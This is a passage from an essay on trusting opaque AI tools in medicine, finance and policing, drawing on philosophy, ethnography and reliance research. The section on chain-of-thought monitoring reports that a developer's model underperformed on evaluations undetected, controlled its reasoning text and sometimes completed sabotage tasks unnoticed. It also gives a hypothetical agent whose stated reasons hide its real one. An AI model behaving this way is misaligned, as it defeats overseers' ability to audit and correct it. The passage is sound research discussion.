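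Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds of evidence from the earlier work. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare a model's answers with known solutions and experimental data. For the classifier, this could mean checking its marks against biopsies. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or only the way the developers built the model, as when a classifier recognises the make of the scanner instead of the disease. The third is the history of earlier successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider especially important in medicine.

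Such evidence may not hold in another place or at a later time. Durán and Jongsma observe that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep sending people from that district for unnecessary surgery.

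Véliz and colleagues also noticed a tension in the theory. Durán and Jongsma say computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere in the same article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma recognise that one worry their critics shared was about reliabilism's merits as an alternative to transparency.

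Their claim about records is modest. A good record justifies a doctor in believing a result, but she needs further reasons to act on it. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the warning, but they cannot work out from its accuracy which course is better for the child.

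In terms of the 1995 model, a record is evidence of ability. The argument for distrust was about whether the trustee takes proper account of the patient's interests, which is closer to benevolence and integrity, and a count of correct diagnoses is little evidence of that. A hospital could consistently accept both positions by believing the classifier's marks because of its record and asking the people who chose the threshold to explain it.

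### The handler and the dog

In a July 2026 article, Wood argues directly against the idea that trust requires transparency. He focuses on military settings but means the argument to apply to medicine too. He adopts Malle and Ullman's division of trust into performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical.

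An opaque targeting system might prove capable and reliable by succeeding in repeated tests under many different conditions. If it also held back whenever the target was unclear or civilians were likely to die, Wood thinks people could reasonably judge it ethical, even if the word is awkward for a machine. Sincerity is the only quality he doubts an AI could have.

Wood recommends a relationship like that of a soldier with a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind and knows that it may disobey, but trusts it because they have trained together and the handler can sense when it is about to misbehave. Similarly, pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency.

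People who work with opaque AI should therefore be "handlers", not just users. They would be present while developers train the system, learn what data it receives, study its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. Once the system is in use, they would decide when to let it act and answer for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help the technicians find out what went wrong.

Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A dog makes its mistakes alone, but a fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails for reasons such as programming faults or corrupted data, so a handler has to learn different warning signs. Handlers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood recounts how a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

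Wood's proposal gives up less transparency than his thesis suggests. The handlers may not know why the system produced a given output, but they know its training data, its testing and its typical failures, which is most of what the hospital manager lacks. Wood thus makes a reasonable case for trusting a system without explanations of single outputs, but not for trusting one that is opaque as a whole. He says that someone who simply buys a trained system cannot expect to use it with full responsibility, and most hospitals are in that position.

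Familiarity with a classifier may also be a poor guide to when it is wrong. A dog's posture can warn its handler that it is about to bolt, but a wrong mark on an X-ray looks the same as a right one. Wood calls his approach a sketch and does not test experimentally whether handlers' gut feelings about AI are accurate.

### Explanations from a second model

If the problem is missing reasons, an obvious remedy is software that supplies them. One common method builds a simpler model without changing the original. To explain a single case, the program makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the original model's output changes, and fits a simple equation to the results. The equation indicates which features most affected the output for cases close to this one. For an X-ray, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the model's output.

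Durán and Jongsma object that this only replaces one problem of trust with another. The doctor now has an appealing picture and believes it represents the model's inner workings, but she has no proof. The program that drew the picture may itself be opaque and may have ignored variables that mattered.

This objection does not apply to an explanation that is a short equation, which plenty of people can read. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original model, is still uncertain. Engineers can partly test this, for example by covering the coloured area of the X-ray and seeing whether the mark changes. Lim and colleagues count only high-fidelity explanations as transparency, and leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most powerful models. The alternative is a model simple enough to understand directly, such as the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, which in their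 view combines very good results with a structure that people can follow.

An explanation can accurately describe what happened inside a model and still be useless. Lim and colleagues discuss Hal, a hypothetical patient from Muralidharan and colleagues. A system recommends palliative care for him instead of chemotherapy, and the explanation shows that it gave great weight to his liking for badminton. Even if the explanation is accurate, Hal cannot tell whether his liking for badminton indicates something about his health or reflects a bias in the data.

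Language models can easily fail in the opposite way, by giving an explanation that convinces people but has nothing to do with how the result came about. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish explanations of how somebody actually reached a decision from justifications of why the decision is right. Lim and colleagues give the example of an employee who reports a colleague for stealing office supplies. The theft justifies the report, but the explanation is that the employee dislikes the colleague and wants him to suffer.

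A hospital could easily have a chatbot write a justification for every mark the classifier makes. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Her patients would have no reason to trust her more, because he would defend her bad decisions just as well. Lim and colleagues accept that a program that also pointed out the classifier's mistakes could be valuable, though it still would not reveal what had produced the mark. Experiments are needed to answer the separate question of whether explanations of any kind lead people to rely on AI more sensibly.

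### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, which developers call the chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text contributes to the answer, since the model generates each new piece of text from what it has already written. But although it reads like the missing account of reasons, the same untraceable calculations produce it, and nothing guarantees that it names the factors that decided the answer. The booking agent might write that it moved an appointment to suit the patient when it actually did so because of an instruction to fill empty slots.

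Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is narrower and concerns whether a person or program reading the text can detect misconduct. Text can leave out a great deal and still give a monitor enough to flag misconduct. In mid-2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

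OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September, supports that description. Astra was harder to monitor than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better able to control the content of its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

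These results come from the developer's own tests, mostly ones in which testers had told the model to evade monitoring, so little can be inferred from them about how often this would happen in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its evaluations Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The company does not measure faithfulness itself. But if a model can control what its reasoning text includes, finding nothing suspicious in that text is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

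Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so do more of the calculation before writing anything. The safety experts whose reactions Fortune (2026) reported were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

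The radiology department can still use an agent's reasoning text to catch mistakes, such as a draft report based on the wrong patient's scan. The department should check the booking system's log to find out whether the agent cancelled an appointment.

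## How professionals use tools whose reasoning they cannot see

Checking an AI agent's log is a work routine, and hospitals, banks and police forces had routines for using opaque tools before they had agents. Organisational researchers have studied some of these routines through ethnography, spending months or years in a workplace to watch people work and ask them about it. Their studies describe what professionals do when a tool contradicts them without giving a reason.

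### One hospital, three departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. The radiologists worked in three departments: one looked for lung cancer on CT scans, one looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. Fieldwork began in January 2019 and included over 500 hours of observation across ten months. The researchers took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students, which allowed the researchers to write it down.

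Each of the three departments had its own AI tool. The tools all used deep neural networks and had published results that compared well with those of radiologists, but none gave reasons for its output. They did not change during the study, because US rules do not let an approved clinical system keep learning while hospitals use it.

The radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed. The departments had similarly positive attitudes to new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way. Yet only the chest radiologists regularly let the tool's results change their diagnoses.

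### How chest radiologists handled disagreement

A CT scan shows the chest as a long series of thin slices. The radiologist searches them for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The slices can also show hundreds of harmless white spots, and some nodules are hard to see because they lie behind ribs. The radiologists worried constantly about missing a nodule.

The tool drew a circle around each suspected nodule. It regularly left out nodules the radiologist had found, and even more often it circled places she had not flagged. She could not tell what it had detected there, so at first the results made her less certain.

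She then zoomed in on the circled spot and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. If the patient had earlier scans, she looked for the same spot on them, because a spot that has not grown in five years is probably harmless. Radiologists used the same techniques on spots they had found themselves.

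Lebovitz and colleagues call this behaviour "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating one's own claims to those of the AI. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists could not question the tool and had to re-examine the scan instead. One was puzzled by three circles in places he had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another saw that two unexpected circles marked parts of the bones, which can resemble nodules. Radiologists who overruled the tool in this way were more confident in their diagnosis than before they checked.

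The radiologists came to depend on this step. When a technical fault kept the tool's results from loading, one radiologist messaged the technician, then called, and put the case aside while she waited. She was reluctant to write her report without the tool, and did so only after going through the scan several more times.

The chest radiologists made more use of the AI tool than anyone else in the study, but this does not mean they trusted it. One of them asked the researchers, "How can you trust the machine that much?" They used the tool by checking the places where it disagreed with them. In the terms of the 1995 model, this checking was a control, and it left them little exposed to the tool's false alarms.

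The radiologists were more vulnerable to error when the tool agreed with them. If neither had found a nodule, the radiologist felt reassured and moved on to her report. She looked more closely only when they disagreed, so a nodule that both had missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Mammograms and bone age

On a typical day each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients, spending on average less than three minutes on each. These radiologists also feared overlooking something, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. Its shape might suggest one answer and the patient's genetic risk another, and colleagues often disagreed.

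The radiologists' tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on a suspected calcification (a fleck of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer), and a plus sign where it detected both. In the large majority of cases, its marks differed from the radiologist's opinion, usually because it had marked more than the radiologist would have. One radiologist could not understand why it had marked certain calcifications when she could see no difference between them and the others on the image.

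The breast radiologists usually glanced again at the place the tool had marked and dismissed the mark as a false alarm. They also would not call off a biopsy of an area that worried them just because the tool had left it unmarked. One described the tool as "just another step for me to do".

These dismissals may have been reasonable. A radiologist learns nothing new from a mark on scar tissue that has looked the same for years. But some radiologists thought the tool useful for dense breast tissue, and one said it detected tiny calcifications better than she did. In another case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more images because of a spot the tool had not marked. A colleague judged from the new images that the spot was benign. If the first radiologist had taken the tool's result into account, the patient might have avoided the visit. Lebovitz and colleagues do not claim that the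 tool was right, since they had no long-term record of the patient's health.

Bone age describes how mature a child's skeleton is, and it helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth with hormones. To measure it, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The paediatric radiologists thought this was a simple task, well suited to a computer, and they were enthusiastic about their tool. In published studies, it had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases.

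At Urbanside, the tool's estimate of the bone age itself roughly agreed with the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. The two figures are compatible because two estimates can differ by a year and both fall within the normal range. The tool gave its answers in years and months, while the radiologists worked in whole years. One radiologist said that if somebody asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer.

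When radiologists disagreed with the bone-age tool, they could only look again at the same X-ray and reference book. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She went over the images again, found nothing new and kept her own figure.

The radiologists at Urbanside wondered which bones the tool relied on, because they gave more weight to the fingers than to the wrist. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that software could produce a heat map for this algorithm, which would at least have addressed the question, but Urbanside was not using that software.

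### Why similar tools led to different use

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three influences on whether professionals examine a tool's results closely: whether the tool can reduce their doubts, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. All three favoured the chest radiologists. They feared missing nodules, the tool showed them where to look, and they could view each place in many ways. They were busy too, but thought the extra time worthwhile.

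Conditions differed in the other departments. The breast radiologists had earlier images and medical records but hardly any time to consult them, and an unexplained mark from the AI tool did little to help them decide whether an abnormality was malignant. The paediatric radiologists had few doubts to begin with, and they had little evidence to consult beyond one X-ray and a book.

This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three departments cannot establish it, because the departments differed in all these respects at once. If a hospital gave its breast radiologists twice as long, they might examine the marks carefully, or they might still dismiss them. Lebovitz and colleagues ask for more research on this point. They also allow that the paediatric radiologists, whose tool dated only from 2018, might still develop a checking routine.

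The authors call what happened in the chest department "engaged augmentation", because the radiologists combined the tool's results with their own knowledge. They say people in the other two departments mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection, which they consider close to automation. That description fits unreflective acceptance, but nearly all the episodes they recount from these departments are of radiologists ignoring the tool. Apart from an extra click, a department that ignores its tool works much as it did before buying it.

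### What checking costs

Lebovitz and colleagues report that the tools took extra time in all three departments, but they do not give a figure in minutes. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are especially unsure. The tools gave one for every case, so even a simple case could lead to a disagreement that somebody had to settle. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, describes how AI made routine diagnoses less routine. Radiologists often weighed the added time against the chance of a more accurate diagnosis.

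Suppliers tend to promote such tools as a way to save time. A manager who believes this may allow less time for each case, which removes the time a radiologist could use to check a result. The hospital would then be paying for a tool while making it harder for its staff to use properly.

A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that a tool needed no explanation if users could see that it performed well. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that a proven record can justify believing a result. The leader's claim was wrong as a prediction about staff, since radiologists in all three departments were troubled by results they could not explain, despite the published performance figures. It may still be right about what radiologists ought to do, but the study cannot be used to settle that question. Without the patients' later health records, nobody could tell whether the radiologists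 or the tools had been right more often.

### Who runs the tool and who interprets it

Nobody at Urbanside could tell a radiologist why the tool had circled a spot, but investment bankers could learn more about their software. Whether they did so depended on how their group divided its work, according to *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021), a two-year observational study of four groups in one bank that used software to produce financial analyses. Anthony had already noted in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018) that such tools increasingly contain assumptions that workers used to make. A program that values companies might fill in a growth rate that an analyst would once have had to choose and defend.

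All four groups had ways to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the material and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In others, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices.

Where juniors and seniors split the work, both routinely took the algorithms for granted without understanding them. Where they interpreted the results together, they were aware of the algorithms and understood how these might affect an analysis. A likely reason is that juniors who only run the software never have to explain what the result means, and seniors who only interpret the result never see which settings produced it. Once juniors have to defend an interpretation, questions about the settings come up.

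According to Anthony, taking the algorithms for granted affected the bankers' analyses. It also limited the juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers. The bank may notice the lack of expertise only years later, when those juniors have become the seniors who are supposed to catch mistakes.

The study should concern any organisation that relies on sign-off. The groups that split the work validated their analyses, and a record of their reviews would have looked sound. A hospital could be in the same position if a junior doctor ran the reporting agent, a consultant signed the drafts, and neither knew which earlier scan the agent had used for comparison.

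### Intermediaries in the Dutch police

Another way to divide the work is to appoint somebody to explain the tool's output to everyone else. The Dutch police did this with the Crime Anticipation System, a machine-learning model that predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows the system's use from October 2016 to April 2019. The fieldwork centred on the intelligence department of one city police station, where one of the researchers did some of the department's work herself.

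The police's own data scientists had built the system. It learned from three years of crime records and from facts about each area, such as house prices and the number of single-parent households. It displayed its predictions as coloured squares on a map, without giving causes for them. The managers who decided where to send patrols rarely looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who until then had mainly searched databases for colleagues. The data scientists assumed that these officers could explain the predictions without understanding the model.

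At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a long list, and the managers made little use of it. The officers then asked the data scientists why particular squares turned red. They received a list of the model's variables, but it did not show which ones had mattered for a given square. One officer said that even knowing the top three variables would help.

The request was modest, because the system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. The data scientists could in principle have listed the largest contributions to any square's prediction, although overlapping variables would have made the list harder to interpret. Instead they maintained that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. The number of predictions did make the system hard to follow, even for them. But the two groups also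 worked in separate buildings and met about twice a year, so the organisation was responsible for some of the opacity.

The intelligence officers next searched the crime records for explanations and may have found a flaw. People who leave home at eight in the morning and return at six in the evening to a broken window know only that the burglary happened between those times. The officers concluded that the system counted such burglaries as happening at the start of that period, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries for the morning. They proposed another way of calculating the times. The data scientists answered that their own method was the only scientifically proven one.

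The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short, concrete advice. The officers cut the list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 places to two, and dropped predictions that made no sense to them. They added what they knew about an area, such as outdated locks or a suspect who had been active there. The managers began to give the officers time in regular meetings. Burglaries in the district fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the system much of the credit, although burglary may have declined for unrelated reasons.

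Eventually the intelligence officers stopped relying on the system. They had someone build a simpler tool, which sorted past police reports and let them see how it found each pattern, and they based their advice on that and their own judgement. They presented the advice on a single slide without naming its source. The managers usually followed it, and only the officers knew that it no longer came from the algorithm.

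The intelligence officers could not see how the system reached its predictions, and the managers could not tell that the officers had replaced those predictions. A manager who said he trusted the system would in fact have been trusting the officers, and so would have been mistaken about what Fulmer and Gelfand call the referent of his trust.

The replacement may have been an improvement, since the officers knew the district and could explain their own figures. But the managers did not know that there were two methods, so they could not ask for a comparison. Police also could not check a prediction as directly as one can check a scan by zooming in. If a patrol goes to a predicted place and sees nothing, it may have deterred a burglar, or the prediction may have been wrong.

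### What an employer can provide

The chest radiologists at Urbanside coped with opacity without any explanation. They had a work routine, evidence they could examine themselves, and enough time to do so. Most of this depends on the employer's decisions, and a more transparent tool would not replace it. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make checking easier, but a doctor also needs time and a reason to read them.

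Evidence may be the hardest of these for the manager of the hypothetical radiology department to provide. Her doctors read ordinary chest X-rays, which are flat images like those used for bone age, so they cannot scroll through one to see whether a spot is a blood vessel. They would need quick access to the patient's earlier images and permission to order a CT scan when a mark is still unclear. If she cannot offer either, doctors who are told to "check the AI" can only look at the same image again.

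She can also decide whether professionals see the tool's result before or after making their own judgement. A doctor who sees it first may never form an independent opinion. At Urbanside, regulatory guidelines for the chest and breast tools required radiologists to reach their own judgement before opening the result, so they always had an independent opinion to compare it with.

Lebovitz and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring professionals to give written reasons when they overrule a tool, which might encourage them to examine its results. It could also discourage them from doing so, because a busy doctor would save time by agreeing. A fairer rule would require reasons in a sample of cases, including some where the professional agreed with the tool and some where they overruled it. The manager also needs somebody at the supplier who will investigate a suspected fault. The Dutch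 intelligence officers investigated burglary times themselves, but nobody was obliged to act on their work.

### How far these findings reach

Ethnography is good at showing how people work and what they make of it. A survey at the Dutch police station might have recorded that managers used the algorithm's predictions, but it would have missed that the intelligence officers had replaced those predictions. But the method cannot show how common such behaviour is elsewhere. These studies cover one well-funded US hospital, one bank and mainly one police station. Researchers also have to decide which episodes are typical, and people may work more carefully when someone is watching them.

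Lebovitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to decisions in which errors have serious consequences and experts have to combine the tool's results with their own knowledge. They exclude uses such as correcting grammar or planning deliveries. They suspect that staff at hospitals with fewer resources, some of which have been buying AI tools eagerly, will check results less carefully than staff at Urbanside did.

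The tools at the hospital and the police station were also much simpler than today's language models and agents. They produced a circle, an age or a coloured square, and users could not ask them anything. A doctor can ask a language model why it called a spot suspicious. She might mistake the exchange for the kind of checking that chest radiologists did, although she has examined only the model's text and not the scan.

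Doctors at Urbanside formed their own conclusion before they saw the tool's, but a doctor who works from an agent's draft report reads the agent's conclusion first. The draft also contains many statements about the new scan, earlier scans and the patient's history, and each must be checked separately. A department that introduces such an agent to save time should first measure how long a doctor takes to verify one draft against the original images and records.

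## What it means for trust to match reliability

The department can measure the effort of checking a draft by the time a doctor needs to verify it. Whether the check is worth that time depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how well she can guess which ones are. Automation researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when they worried about control rooms and early computerised decision aids. They wanted people to trust a machine as much as its performance justified, and no more.

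### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit. Research on AI now mostly speaks of over-reliance, meaning following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, meaning rejecting it when it is right.

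Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour, and a classifier marks nine of their scans but also 9% of the healthy ones. It then produces about 89 false alarms and nine correct ones. A doctor who starts to ignore the marks is under-relying on the tool, but she does so because the threshold produces so many false alarms.

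They also used the word "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a task without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. Staff are left with whatever the machine cannot do, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), operators may also not recognise that they can choose between automated and manual methods, or may misjudge the value of each.

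### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, although someone who trusts too little may merely be unconvinced. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a large drop in capability lowers trust only a little.

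A doctor can be well calibrated and still have no resolution. Suppose the radiology department's classifier is right on 95% of ordinary scans, which are four-fifths of the work, and on 70% of scans taken at the bedside with a portable machine, so that it is right 90% of the time overall. A doctor who expects it to be right 90% of the time on every scan is correct on average, but she trusts it slightly too little on ordinary scans and far too much on bedside ones.

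Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust varies with the part of the system and the situation. With high functional specificity, trust reflects the capability of each part of a system, so a doctor might trust the reporting agent to fetch earlier scans but not to compare them. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as capability changes from one moment or situation to the next, so the doctor would be more careful in the week the department installs a new scanner. A doctor whose trust has low temporal specificity would adjust only after a long run of results.

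In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of calibration to a model Muir published in 1987, and note that Lee and See built on work by Cohen and colleagues from 1998. But they found no single definition of appropriate trust in the research that followed.

### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

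Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, whereas in the 1995 model it is a willingness. They separate trust from intentions and behaviour because workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

The trust people report is an uncertain guide to what they rely on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, mention a bank customer who distrusts her adviser but follows his advice because it is her best option.

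Most researchers now call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and override incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. They conclude that neither trust ratings nor how often people agree with the AI shows whether reliance is appropriate. Someone who agrees with the AI in nine cases out of ten may have accepted all of its mistakes.

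### Answer, advice, answer again

Twenty of those 22 experiments used a procedure from older research on advice between people. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The radiologists at Urbanside worked in a similar order, although nobody there knew the right answers. For estimates on a continuous scale, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "weight of advice". A radiologist who first puts a bone age at 10, sees an estimate of 12 and settles on 11 has moved halfway.

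For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. If they agree from the start and the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Two rates describe what happens in the disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches, out of the cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right.
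- Relative self-reliance is how often she holds firm, out of the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong.

Measuring whether trust matches reliability requires both the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and the rate at which they keep their own when it is wrong, because a person can raise either rate by following advice more or less often regardless of its quality. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that used examples raised the first rate and lowered the second.

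### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right in 74 cases, only the person in 6, only the AI in 16, and neither in 4. Alone, the person scores 80 and the AI scores 90. Because each question has only two answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in 22 cases. If the person keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees, the final score depends on what she does in those 22.

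| What the person does in the 22 disagreements | Final score | Switches when the AI is right (16 cases) | Holds firm when the AI is wrong (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| Always switches | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Switches in 16, chosen at random | about 87 | 73% | 27% |
| Switches in the right 16 | 96 | 100% | 100% |

The random switcher changes her answer in 16 of the 22 disagreements, or 73%. On average, she adopts the AI's answer in 11.6 of the 16 cases where it is right and keeps her own in 1.6 of the 6 where she is right. Adding the 74 cases she gets right when she and the AI agree gives a score of about 87. The person who switches in the right 16 cases gets all 22 disagreements right and scores 96. Both end up agreeing with the AI in 94 cases out of 100, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from resolution, and a researcher who measured only average reliance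 would find no difference between them.

The random switcher also appears perfectly calibrated, because she sides with the AI in 16 of the 22 disagreements, the same number in which it is right. But she would have scored higher, at 90, if she had sided with it every time. Schemmer and colleagues, following earlier work by Talone, point out that if errors are random, with no recognisable pattern, people should always follow whichever performs better on average, the AI or their own judgement. Judging case by case helps only if some errors are systematic, as with the bedside scans, and the person can learn to recognise them.

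*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results people get with an AI to those the human or the AI would get alone, and to the best possible result from combining their answers. For example, a department might accurately report that its doctors' scores rose from 80 to 87 with a tool, but omit that the tool alone would have scored 90.

Results also depend on the measure. In ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers counted every acceptance of a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, even when the person had already given the same answer. By that count, even the person who scores 96 over-relies in 4 of the 10 cases in which the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude those 4 because she had given the same wrong answers before seeing the AI's advice. A single combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*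 (2026), explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

All these measures assess reliance in hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls appropriate reliance poorly defined, and the usual definition can be unfair to a careful user. A doctor who follows a model that is right 99 times in 100, with no sign that it is wrong this time, has made a reasonable decision, but the definition still classes it as inappropriate reliance.

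The experiments also do not closely resemble professional work. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or workers from online platforms, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. The procedure does not fit the reporting agent well either, because a doctor who starts from the agent's draft never records a first answer of her own.

### When to check an output

In an experiment, the participant can only accept or reject the advice. At work she can also look into it first, at a cost. Checking is worthwhile when

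error probability × loss × chance that the check catches the error > cost of the check.

Suppose an uncorrected error in one of the agent's drafts causes a loss of $5,000, a check catches 60% of errors, and each check takes $40 of the doctor's time. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $60 on average, which is more than it costs. If 1% of drafts contain an error, it saves $30, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is about 1.3%. This assumes that correcting a caught error costs nothing extra and that the check doesn't introduce new mistakes. It also assumes that somebody knows the error rate, which may not be true for an opaque system.

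Resolution can make checking worthwhile even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking every draft. Suppose the average rate is 1%, but all the errors fall in a quarter of the drafts, where the rate is 4%. Checking all 100 drafts costs $1,000 more than it saves. If the doctor can recognise the risky quarter and checks only those 25 drafts, each check costs $40 and saves $120 on average, so the hospital gains $2,000.

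So far, the party that pays for the check has also been the one that suffers the loss. In the radiology department, these are usually different people. If the doctor has to finish the same number of reports whether or not she checks, checking takes up her own unpaid time, while a patient bears most of the harm from an error. At a 2% error rate, the check is still worth $60 to everyone together. If complaints and embarrassment harm the doctor by the equivalent of a tenth of the loss, the check is worth only $6 to her. On self-interest alone, she would start checking only when more than about 13% of drafts were wrong.

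Many doctors would check the agent's work out of concern for the patient, even if the time this took were not counted as part of their own work. But if a doctor skips checks only because of her workload, an observer could easily mistake this for trust in the agent. Counting the time for checks as part of her work would change her decision, while a training course on the agent's weaknesses would not.

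The opposite problem arises if a manager answers for errors but does not pay for the doctors' time. Checking costs him nothing, so he will demand it even at an error rate of 1% or 0.1%, where it costs more than it saves. The doctors may respond by ticking the box without looking. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh mental effort against its benefits, and over-rely less when a correct answer matters to them. Their example contrasts the stakes of sending one's boss an unprofessional email with those of judging the mood of a tweet.

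### What trust questionnaires measure

Organisations that want to know whether staff trust a tool usually send out a survey, and they have many to choose from. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that counted 30 scales, plus many single questions, each made up for one study. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reports equally varied definitions and measures across 45 questionnaire studies. Some focus on a system's competence and others on an emotional bond with it.

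McGrath and colleagues tested the most widely used trust scale, which dates from 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. People who read about an AI that performed well or behaved with integrity gave clearly higher trust scores than those who read about a worse one. McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-statement version, because stopping people to answer 12 interrupts their work and may change how they treat the system.

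Their analysis found that the 12 statements measure two related things, roughly trust and distrust. Responses to all 12 are usually averaged into one number, so a doctor who is confident in a model but suspicious of its supplier's motives could receive the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion.

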